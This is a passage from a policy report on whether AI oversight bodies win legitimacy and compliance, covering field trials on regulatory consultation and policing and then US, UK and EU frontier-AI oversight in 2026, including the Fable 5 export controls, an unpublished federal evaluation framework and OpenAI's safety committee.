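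Events elsewhere can also mislead people. Suppose the licensing body refused the model because it had a 5% chance of causing a serious attack if released. A company in another country then releases an equally risky model, and no attack follows. The security firm will probably cite this as proof that the refusal was a mistake. But at a risk of 5%, 19 out of 20 such releases would pass without an attack, so one safe release is very weak evidence that the refusal was wrong. If the licensing body had published its risk estimate when it refused the licence, it could point out that it had expected most such releases to go well. Over many decisions, outsiders could also check whether its estimates were about right.

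## Field trials that measure compliance

People who tell a researcher they would accept a decision may act differently when a rule costs them money. Researchers can check this in a field trial by changing how a real authority treats randomly chosen people or firms and recording what happens. The trial closest to AI oversight involved factories in Vietnam, while most of the others involved the police.

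### A chemical-safety rule in Vietnam

In 2014 Vietnam's labour ministry drafted a rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, used it to test whether firms comply better with a rule after a chance to comment on it. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government. Its representatives visited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi, which the researchers had randomly divided into three groups:

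- Placebo firms watched a video about the chamber's general efforts to collect businesses' views on draft rules.
- Informed firms received the draft and a summary of 11 clauses likely to cost them money or effort, and watched a video about those clauses.
- Consulted firms received the same information, and the visitors then asked them what each clause would cost and how to improve it. A few months later they also received a report on how the draft had changed.

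About 13 months after these visits, the chamber sent chemical-safety auditors to offer free advice on complying with the rule. The auditors didn't know what the trial was testing. Managers at 830 firms answered a questionnaire and then decided whether to let the auditor onto the factory floor. Auditors who got in rated the factory on each clause that applied to it.

| | Placebo | Informed | Consulted |
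|---|---|---|---|
| Firms in the second round | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Admitted the auditor | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Clauses complied with, counting refusals as 0% | 36% | 35% | 40% |

Malesky and Taussig's introduction puts the consulted firms' compliance at 42%, slightly higher than the average in their results.

In both rounds, managers also said whether officials had "sufficient understanding of business like this one" to regulate it well. Agreement rose by 24 percentage points among consulted firms, from 50% to 73%, and by 17 points among the others, from 52% to 69%. Consultation therefore accounts for only about 7 points of the rise among consulted firms. The rest may be due to the friendly visits every firm received.

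The question measures belief in officials' competence, not in their right to give orders. Malesky and Taussig avoided asking directly about the government's authority because managers in a one-party state might not have answered honestly.

Whether firms let auditors into their factories is better evidence, because it measures what firms did. After adjustment for differences such as size and industry, consulted firms were about 9 percentage points more likely than informed firms to admit the auditor. The unadjusted gap between consulted and placebo firms was 6 points, which could be due to chance. Malesky and Taussig had not listed access as an outcome in the plan they registered before the trial, so this result is somewhat more tentative than it looks.

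### Why being asked might matter

Comparing the informed and placebo groups tests whether consultation improves compliance simply by teaching firms what a rule requires. Informed firms were more than twice as likely as placebo firms to have heard of the draft, but they were no more likely to admit auditors or comply. Malesky and Taussig also sent the later report on the draft to 97 randomly chosen informed firms, and it made no detectable difference.

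The design doesn't fully separate the effect of information from the effect of legitimacy. Discussing a rule clause by clause may teach a manager more than watching a video, and consulted firms did remember the draft better. A long conversation about a rule could also make a firm expect inspectors to enforce it.

The consulted firms seem to have responded to being asked for comments, whether or not they had anything useful to say, which fits Lind's finding that people value speaking even when it is too late to affect the decision. Cheaper compliance under a rule rewritten to suit them is a less likely explanation, because 72% of them offered no comment clear and substantial enough for regulators to use. When Malesky and Taussig excluded the other 28%, along with similar firms from the other two groups, the advantage of consulted over informed firms grew to 19 points for access and 13 for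 compliance. A further adjustment for differences between auditors roughly halved both figures.

The auditors also checked four requirements that nobody had mentioned during the first visits, two from the same rule and two from a fire-safety rule. Consulted firms did no better on these, which is harder to explain by legitimacy. If managers had come to believe more strongly in the government's right to regulate, they should have complied better with its other requirements too. They may instead have felt committed to the clauses they had discussed.

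### Firms that kept the auditors out

Auditors couldn't rate the 38% of firms that refused to admit them. Malesky and Taussig counted these firms as having zero compliance, reasoning that they probably had something to hide. Managers at these firms did have a lower opinion of the rule and were more likely to think that officials use regulations to extract bribes.

The consulted firms' average is higher only because fewer of them refused auditors, and each refusal was counted as zero compliance. Dividing each group's compliance by the share of firms that admitted auditors (36/0.60, 35/0.58 and 40/0.66) gives about 60% in every group, so among the factories that auditors saw, consulted firms complied no better than the rest. The next table shows how each group's average changes with the assumed compliance of the firms that refused.

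| Assumed compliance of firms that refused | Placebo | Informed | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 35% | 40% |
| 30% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Malesky and Taussig ran a more sophisticated version of this calculation. The effect remained statistically significant if the firms that refused auditors complied with no more than about 32% of clauses, roughly half the rate of the firms that auditors saw. It disappeared if they complied with about 60%.

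Consultation may have improved safety even though compliance rates were equal among inspected factories. It may also have persuaded some badly run factories to let auditors in, which would have lowered the average for consulted firms. Malesky and Taussig therefore looked separately at districts where auditors got into more than 80% of factories. There, the share of clauses that firms complied with was about 6 percentage points higher among consulted firms, but with only 207 firms the difference could be due to chance.

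The trial is therefore better evidence that consultation makes firms open to inspection than that it makes factories safer. Openness would still be valuable to an AI testing institute that can't compel developers to hand over their models, because its tests would be voluntary, like the Vietnamese audits.

### When a government asks and doesn't listen

Malesky and Taussig (2017), in *The danger of not listening to firms*, studied a representative sample of Vietnamese firms and found that taking part in designing a regulation made firms more likely to comply only if they thought the government was responsive to their input. Firms that took part but thought it unresponsive were less likely to comply than firms that had not taken part. Some of this may reflect prior attitudes, since a manager who already dislikes the government may both call it unresponsive and ignore its rules. But the result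 resembles that of the Flemish experiment in which people thought worse of a government that ignored its citizens' panel.

In the chemical-safety trial, firms' comments contributed directly to only three changes in the draft. Most consulted firms had made no specific request, so they had little reason to feel ignored. An AI developer with a large policy team would make many detailed requests and check what happened to each one, so a regulator would probably have to explain its refusals much more carefully than the ministry did to a small factory.

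### Police roadblocks in Queensland and Scotland

In 2009 and 2010, police in Queensland, Australia, tested a fairer way to stop drivers for random breath tests. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to the usual stop, which lasted less than half a minute, or a longer conversation (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, 2012). In the longer version, officers said they had chosen the driver at random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for the driver's views on preventing crime, and thanked the driver.

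Officers handed out 21,000 questionnaires, and 13% came back, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates criminal justice programmes. Drivers who had the longer conversation were more satisfied with the police by 0.18 standard deviations. They also reported more compliance with the officer's instructions, by 0.07 standard deviations. This is a very small effect on a very limited kind of compliance, since almost any driver at a roadblock will take the test. The trial did not include data on whether anyone later drove drunk. More drivers in the experimental group said the stop had changed their views of the police (17.4% against 12.5%), but these figures could include drivers whose views got worse.

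A Scottish team repeated the trial in the winter of 2013–14 and got the opposite result. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* describes how the team randomly assigned Scotland's 20 road policing units, in matched pairs, to normal practice or a new approach. Officers using the new approach carried a card of points to cover, such as the reason for the stop, and gave each driver a leaflet. Drivers' ratings of the officers' fairness and their satisfaction with the stop fell relative to the units that kept to normal practice. The new approach had no clear effect on general trust in the police or on their perceived legitimacy.

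The Scottish result is uncertain because only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back and the declines met a looser standard of statistical significance, which chance alone would meet one time in ten. Still, all seven of the trial's measures worsened.

The two police forces started from different positions. Queensland's usual stops were abrupt, so even a short conversation was a noticeable improvement. Scottish officers already explained their stops and tried to put drivers at ease, and on every question about the stop, at least 80% of drivers rated them positively. A checklist could add little to that and may have made some conversations less natural. Similarly, a regulator that already talks to a company every week may gain nothing from adding a formal hearing.

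### Training officers to be fair

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues tested a much stronger change in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022). They randomly assigned half of 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice, and the other half to officers with half a day of training in patrol tactics. The patrols lasted nine months.

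Observers who rode along without knowing which training each officer had received rated the trained officers 0.39 standard deviations higher for fairness. Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime was 14% lower on the streets they patrolled than on the comparison streets, after adjusting for earlier crime. There was no clear difference in residents' calls to report crime, or in recorded crime in the six months after the patrols ended.

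Residents of these streets became less likely than residents of the comparison streets to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. But their views of police legitimacy and of how fairly the police behaved in general did not change measurably. This is a problem for Tyler's theory, because if fairer policing reduced crime here, it apparently did so without making the police seem fairer or more legitimate.

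Weisburd and colleagues suggest that residents' views of legitimacy stayed the same partly because untrained officers still answered emergency calls in the same streets. They estimate that the trained officers provided only about half of all policing there. Part of the fall in recorded crime may reflect how the police record it, since fewer arrests can mean fewer reports. However, the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where the police made few arrests anyway.

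### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

Nagin and Telep accept that people who feel the police treat them fairly tend to consider the police legitimate, and that people who consider the police legitimate tend to obey the law. They object that these are only correlations between opinions, or between an opinion and reported behaviour. To justify a reform, researchers would have to show that a policy changes how officers treat people and that people then obey the law more. The hot-spots trial, which Telep helped to run, came after their reviews and provides some evidence of this, but only for recorded crime.

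Others think researchers have already shown that fairness matters. The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, concludes that rigorous experiments have identified a causal link between procedural justice and police legitimacy. Posch reaches a similar conclusion in a doctoral thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, which combines the Scottish data with five online experiments. In this analysis, encounters change how legitimate people think the police are by changing how fairly treated they feel. That is compatible with the disappointing Scottish result, because a clumsy script that makes people feel less fairly treated should also make them think worse of the police.

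Neither reply fully answers Nagin and Telep, who are asking about compliance as well as legitimacy. Pooled results come closer. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarizes a review of 28 studies of police programmes that used at least one principle of procedural justice. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, gave these odds ratios:

| Outcome | Evaluations | Odds ratio |
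|---|---|---|
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 8 | 1.62 |
| Satisfaction and confidence | 29 | 1.75 |
| Perceived legitimacy | 7 | 1.58* |

The asterisk marks a result too uncertain to distinguish from chance. An odds ratio of 1.62 means that if 50% of people would have cooperated without the programme, about 62% did so with it.

The effect is substantial, but it can't be credited to fairness alone, because a programme needed only one element of procedural justice to qualify. The review doesn't show that legitimacy is unaffected, since the estimate for legitimacy is almost as large as the one for compliance and is based on only seven evaluations. It also doesn't show whether people cooperated because they thought the police had a right to give orders or because going along with a polite officer is easier.

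### Rules that people make for themselves

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control because they can keep a rule the same and change only its source. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman did this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. Two AI developers face something similar if each could gain customers by cutting its safety testing short, but both would be worse off after an accident. According to Malesky and Taussig, players were more likely to comply with rules that rewarded cooperation after learning that the rules came from consultation with their fellow players.

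The game resembles competition between AI developers more closely than a Vietnamese chemical store does, because each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A developer that helped to write a testing standard might follow it partly because it expects the others to do the same. But laboratory players risk small sums and bear all the consequences themselves, while AI developers could agree on a standard that suits all of them and leaves the public at risk.

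### From factories to AI developers

Most of the Vietnamese firms were small, and few had ever influenced a rule. In a 2016 survey, 61% of the country's private firms thought the state favoured large, well-connected companies. A request for their opinion was therefore unusual, and consultation affected smaller firms the most. OpenAI, by contrast, had already discussed GPT-5.6 at length with US officials, so one more invitation to comment would hardly change its view of the government.

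In this respect, the leading developers are more like the Scottish drivers, who were already used to courteous treatment. The Vietnamese result probably applies better to companies that officials rarely talk to, such as small developers and businesses that build products on other companies' models. Telling these companies that their peers have taken part may be cheaper than visiting each one. In *How do firms feel about participation by their peers*, Malesky and Taussig (2019) ran an online experiment with 121 managers in Ho Chi Minh City. Learning that other firms had taken part improved managers' opinion of the state's regulatory authority, though not of the regulation itself.

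Consultation could also have the opposite effect on frontier AI developers. After consultation, Vietnamese managers thought that officials understood their business. But a frontier developer usually knows far more about its models than the government does, so long discussions could convince its engineers that the regulator doesn't understand the models well enough to oversee them. Consultation would work better if the officials taking part had tested similar models themselves.

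The firms in Vietnam also had a selfish reason to comply. A chemical fire can destroy the owner's factory, and owners of small firms often work on the site. Malesky and Taussig therefore doubt that their result automatically extends to rules on pollution or food, where outsiders suffer most of the harm. Frontier AI resembles those cases, because if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears most of the damage.

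Average effects are also less useful because there are so few developers. Suppose ten companies build frontier models and six would give a testing institute access without being consulted. Raising the probability of access by 6 to 9 percentage points, as in Vietnam, would add less than one company on average. The institute might still benefit if consultation led the six to share more, for example by giving testers a version of the model without its safeguards, but the Vietnamese trial measured only whether firms let auditors in.

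Malesky and Taussig acknowledge that no government could send someone to discuss every new rule with every affected firm, but a regulator could easily afford to meet ten AI developers in person. In *Will going digital impact the potential of 'notice-and-comment' in developing countries*, they express doubt that consultation works as well when it moves fully online.

### How consultation can look like capture

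Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. Consultation can lead to capture because companies use their comments to ask for weaker rules. Malesky and Taussig cite research on US agencies in which comments from businesses were more likely than other comments to change the final rule. Weaker rules are easier to obey, so they raise compliance too. A high compliance rate therefore can't show that consultation has served the public.

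Even honest consultation can look like regulatory capture. The Vietnamese draft banned welding within 20 metres of a chemical storehouse. One firm asked for a shorter distance where a wall separated the two. The revised draft reduced the distance to 15 metres, whether or not there was a wall. According to Malesky and Taussig, the drafting committee made that change on its own, not in response to the firm's comment. But a worker who compared the comment with the new draft would see a company asking for a concession and the government granting a bigger one.

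This problem would be worse for AI regulators. Developers cooperate more readily when they can see that their comments made a difference, but visible changes would make the public suspicious. Because there are so few developers, outsiders could often trace a concession to a particular company. Many Americans are already inclined to distrust such changes, since Verasight's survey found widespread suspicion of the rules that AI companies propose.

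Private meetings with developers could also do more harm than good. If weekly meetings persuade one more developer to admit testers but convince voters that the testers work for the industry, the next government may find it easy to close the institute. But if the regulator keeps developers at a distance, it would lose technical information and perhaps access to models that it has no legal power to demand.

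A regulator could reduce the conflict by limiting what developers can influence. The three changes that firms' comments led to in Vietnam were mostly practical. They clarified what kind of washing facilities a storehouse needed, allowed a protective shield instead of distance when workers mixed solvents, and explained an ambiguous term. An AI regulator could likewise let developers advise on how to run a test securely or how to format a report, but decide the acceptable level of risk without them. It could also publish each request with its reply, and give critics of the industry as many meetings as developers. This would fit the Belgian finding that consulting organized groups helps legitimacy only when participation is balanced.

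None of these trials measured both sides of the conflict. Malesky and Taussig surveyed managers, but not the workers the rule protected. There are too few frontier developers for a randomized trial, but many more companies build products on their models. A regulator could consult a random half of those companies about a draft rule on reporting accidents, then count how many reports each half submits. Researchers could also show random samples of the public accurate accounts of the rule that either mention or omit the consultation, and ask whom they think the rule serves.

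## How government oversight of frontier AI has been conducted and received

People know about AI oversight in practice from case reports, mostly by journalists, lawyers and campaign groups. These reports can show how a feature of an oversight body works, such as how a government's secret testing rules affect companies. But they can't show whether the secrecy weakened public belief in the government's right to decide, because too much else changed at the same time and the people who speak to reporters are mostly officials, company staff and critics who already hold firm views.

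### Testers that depend on agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appoints its leaders and pays for it out of taxes. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't order them to delay a release, so a developer that disputes a finding has no order to appeal. Ordinary users' only formal way to put their views to the institute is through their members of Parliament.

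Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. The president appoints the department's head, and Congress approves its budget. In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A group from several agencies would test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* adds that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details or any controls it might impose after a bad result.

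The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either.

Still, the two institutes have published some of their work. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on their pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, and the UK institute continues to publish results for selected models. In June 2026 US officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Gizmodo article also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

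A pause harms a tester more than it would harm a regulator with legal powers, because the tester's influence depends on people believing its findings. Developers can still receive the results privately, but their customers learn only whether a model is late.

### Ten days from a voluntary framework to an export ban

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and officials would choose those partners together.

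The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, would decide which models the framework covered, based on a classified test of how well a model could carry out cyberattacks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role. The order ruled out mandatory licensing and gave nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. It provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work.

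Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, added that safety frameworks should be "developed through democratic institutions, informed by technical expertise and broad stakeholder input". The order provided for input from only one group outside government, the developers.

Ten days later the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the models and imposed the controls when that failed, according to the trade publication Capacity.

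Several cybersecurity leaders quickly signed a letter urging the government to reverse the measures, as eWeek reported in *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*. Their opinion carried some weight because they defend against the attacks the government feared. But many people in cybersecurity also use these models in their work, so they had an interest in the outcome.

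Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let about 100 approved companies and government agencies use Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as it announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. Rival developers therefore couldn't learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment, and customers couldn't judge whether the model had become safer. Customers also had no chance to be heard during those two weeks, although Anthropic had ample opportunity.

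By then OpenAI had agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and pressed the administration to establish a regular process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

### A framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the AI model evaluation framework on time, in a seven-page document dated 31 July. On 4 August they went over it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. They told the companies that they would not publish it.

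The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to "many more" companies. This consultation was much narrower than the administration's 2025 consultation on its AI Action Plan, which was open to anyone and received more than 10,000 comments.

In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that even companies with access to the framework had no copy to consult and were essentially relying on memory. The framework also had no procedure for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release.

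The scope of Trump's AI framework is known through people who attended the briefings. They told reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download, so two equally dangerous models could be treated differently.

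In October, the policy specialist Adam Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on the legal website Lawfare. The article listed what outsiders still didn't know about the framework, including which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK institute, which can't test a model that a developer isn't free to share.

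### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a further set of voluntary commitments with the White House. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that the plan raised questions about enforcement.

A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. On 15 October it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. The council could add scientific expertise, but the president appoints its members too, and Feinstein's experiments give little reason to think that close ties to the president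 reassure the public.

The accord had no deadlines before December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is keeping its promises.

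The White House published these commitments, so anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by the deadline. But the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may fear losing the contract after a harsh report. The same problem exists in financial auditing, where many governments have set up a public body to inspect the auditors. A similar body for AI would give outsiders some reason to believe a favourable report.

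### Has the United States created a licensing system?

In a longer article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. In Conner's account, the government sets the standards that models must meet, decides who gets early access and influences when the public can use them. Developers who consider refusing a request also know what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning think tank, but critics elsewhere reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an article from the Foundation for American Innovation, which favours technological progress and limited government, had already called the voluntary programme a de facto system of preapproval.

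Officially, companies remain free to release their models. There is also a legal argument that a real licensing system would require a new law. According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, courts would quickly block a permit process with no basis in statute.

Courts can only block what someone challenges, though. A company that agrees to a request has little to challenge, and if it sues, it may lose the goodwill of the officials who will review its next model. Export controls are also hard to contest because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, their usual legal basis, exempts them from notice-and-comment requirements and from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies.

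The evidence that refusal brings punishment is thin because it comes from one company. Anthropic declined to pause and then received an order, which fits Conner's account. It also fits the government's account, in which the company wouldn't voluntarily fix a serious security problem. Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration for months over military uses of its models. One commentator in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the news site Transformer, suspects that this dispute mattered more than fear of the model. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell these explanations apart.

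Whether or not the system should be called licensing, developers bear the burdens of a licence without some of the protections. A licence applicant usually knows the criteria in advance, receives a written decision and can appeal. Conner accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He asks Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them.

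### The case for speed and secrecy

If a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, criminals can keep using it while the government consults. The fastest procedure in Feinstein and Walters' experiments added four months, whereas the export controls took effect immediately and ended 18 days later. Advance notice might also have led attackers to use the model heavily before it became unavailable. For these reasons, Congress could exempt an AI regulator from some of the usual procedural rules, as it already has for export controls.

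Secrecy can be useful in oversight. A developer that knows what a test contains can train its model to pass without making it any safer. Publishing a threshold might show foreign governments which AI abilities US officials fear most. Companies may also tell officials more about their models if they trust those officials to keep the information from competitors.

An administration official defended the decision not to publish the framework, telling The Next Web that the document wasn't classified but that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

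These arguments are strong for keeping test questions and details of an unfixed security flaw secret. They are much weaker for a document about who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how a developer can object, since none of that would help an attacker. The argument about speed applies to emergencies, but officials had two months to write the framework and could have published at least an outline and invited comments for a few weeks.

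Secrecy can also discourage the cooperation it is meant to secure. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported worries that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer their models, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. These are often the smaller or newer companies that officials know least about. Outsiders with very different politics have also objected on principle. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that keeping the framework private goes against the rule of law, under which people should be able to know the rules that apply to them.

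Some critics would object even to a fast and open system because they oppose giving the government power to vet AI models at all. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that standards should grow out of industry practice because licensing adapts slowly and protects established companies from new ones. The risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on US models could help Chinese competitors.

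### The European Commission's AI Office

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which appoints its staff and funds it from the EU budget. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict them or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

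The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk" and sets a public test for them: a model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission applies the label. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one. The American test measures hacking ability directly and is probably a better guide to the risk, but nobody outside the process can check how officials apply it.

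Before it fines a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The developer can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can file formal complaints about that model's developer. The small software firm that had no way to reach US officials in June would have this option in Europe, but a complaint about a developer does little for a firm that objects to the regulator blocking a model.

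The Commission also consulted widely on a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups contributed. This open process did not win everyone over. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the finished code in 2025, but Meta, one of the largest developers, refused and said that Europe was heading in the wrong direction on AI. Campaigners against corporate lobbying complained that model developers had better access to the drafters than everyone else.

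By early December 2026, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how it will use them.

### How the three arrangements compare

The table compares the arrangements by design. It doesn't measure how people perceive them.

| | UK institute and CAISI | US pre-release access | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Developers negotiate access; the public has no formal route | Three leading developers commented on a draft; officials invited no public comments | Over 1,000 contributors to the code; developers have a right to reply before a fine |
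| Neutrality | No power to favour a company by blocking its rival, but both sit in departments that also promote the AI industry | Officials apply unpublished criteria and leave out open models | One set of published rules and a court to enforce them, but the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry |
| Transparency | The UK institute publishes selected results; officials told CAISI in June to pause its reports | Framework, tests and threshold all secret | Law, threshold and code public; developers' documents confidential |
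| Expertise | Specialist testers on staff | NSA decides which models count, with classified tests | Own technical staff and a panel of independent scientists |

The EU has the most complete set of procedures, while the American system has shown that it can act fast. Within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, nobody could use Fable 5. The European Commission has to hear a developer before fining it, which takes time. Europe's published rules may lead developers to change their conduct in advance, but a regulator can't easily show the public an accident that its rules prevented.

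The three differ least in expertise. The NSA employs many specialists in cyberattack, and moving the decision there may have improved its technical quality. But the agency works in secret and publishes nothing, so people have to take its skill on trust. It offers neither the technical report nor the protection from politicians that came with expertise in Feinstein's experiments.

### Lawsuits and complaints

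The clearest organized response to the US framework is a lawsuit by the non-profit group Protect Democracy. On 1 September it sued four federal bodies to obtain the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group agrees that frontier models need rigorous safety and security testing, but it objects that the executive chooses which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight by Congress or the public.

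In September the group and the government reached an agreement about the documents. The government then declined to hand over the key ones, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official list of what the government held back, which comes to 30 records and 60 pages:

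- The framework itself, at seven pages.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, that named the partners officials had cleared for early access to a model.

The messages began on 25 June, so the government was already clearing individual customers more than a month before officials finished the framework for doing so. The government says the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

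The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption, writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption covers classified information, but in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified some or all of it since then, and no court has yet ruled on whether they can withhold it. A change like this makes people suspect an excuse, whether or not officials had a good reason for it.

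Protect Democracy, Conner and Anthropic all accept that government should have some power over dangerous models but object to how this government has used it. Polls likewise found much more support for a general power to block models than confidence in the government's judgment in the Fable 5 case. However, these critics had lawyers, policy staff and a reason to follow the details. Most Americans have probably never heard of the framework, so the lawsuit isn't evidence of what they would think of it.

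### Votes on data centres

Some ordinary people have been given a more direct say through local votes on data centres. On 3 November 2026 a proposed data centre ban was on the ballot in Alhambra, California. Another was on the ballot in Emporia, Kansas, under a temporary court order, and Ohio's Supreme Court ordered a special election on a ban in Trenton, according to Bot Mutiny.

Votes like these are much more about electricity, water and land than AI safety rules. Neighbours who fear a strain on the local power or water supply would object just as much to a data centre that had nothing to do with AI. A vote against one therefore doesn't show whether residents support a licensing regime or trust CAISI. The towns were also not a random sample, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized.

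The votes are more useful as evidence that some people want to make such decisions themselves, because a ballot measure, unlike a public comment, takes the choice away from officials.

A safety regulator can do little about worries over power and water, because passing safety tests doesn't reduce how much of either a model uses. Local officials who want a data center approved would need to show residents independent figures on water, power and cost before the vote. They could also agree to limits that the town itself can enforce.

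## Company boards, trusts and outside evaluators

An AI company can hold back its own model before any regulator knows about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each created a body whose job includes putting safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Polls measure trust in AI companies and their leaders, but not in these bodies. The closest evidence on how the public might see them comes from social media, where companies have tried several ways of deciding which posts to remove.

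### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit company four years later. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

The foundation's safety and security committee has the most direct power over models. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring. These terms let the committee halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, as they allowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, not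 its stockholders' profits.

OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, and a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over these terms. The company must also report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.

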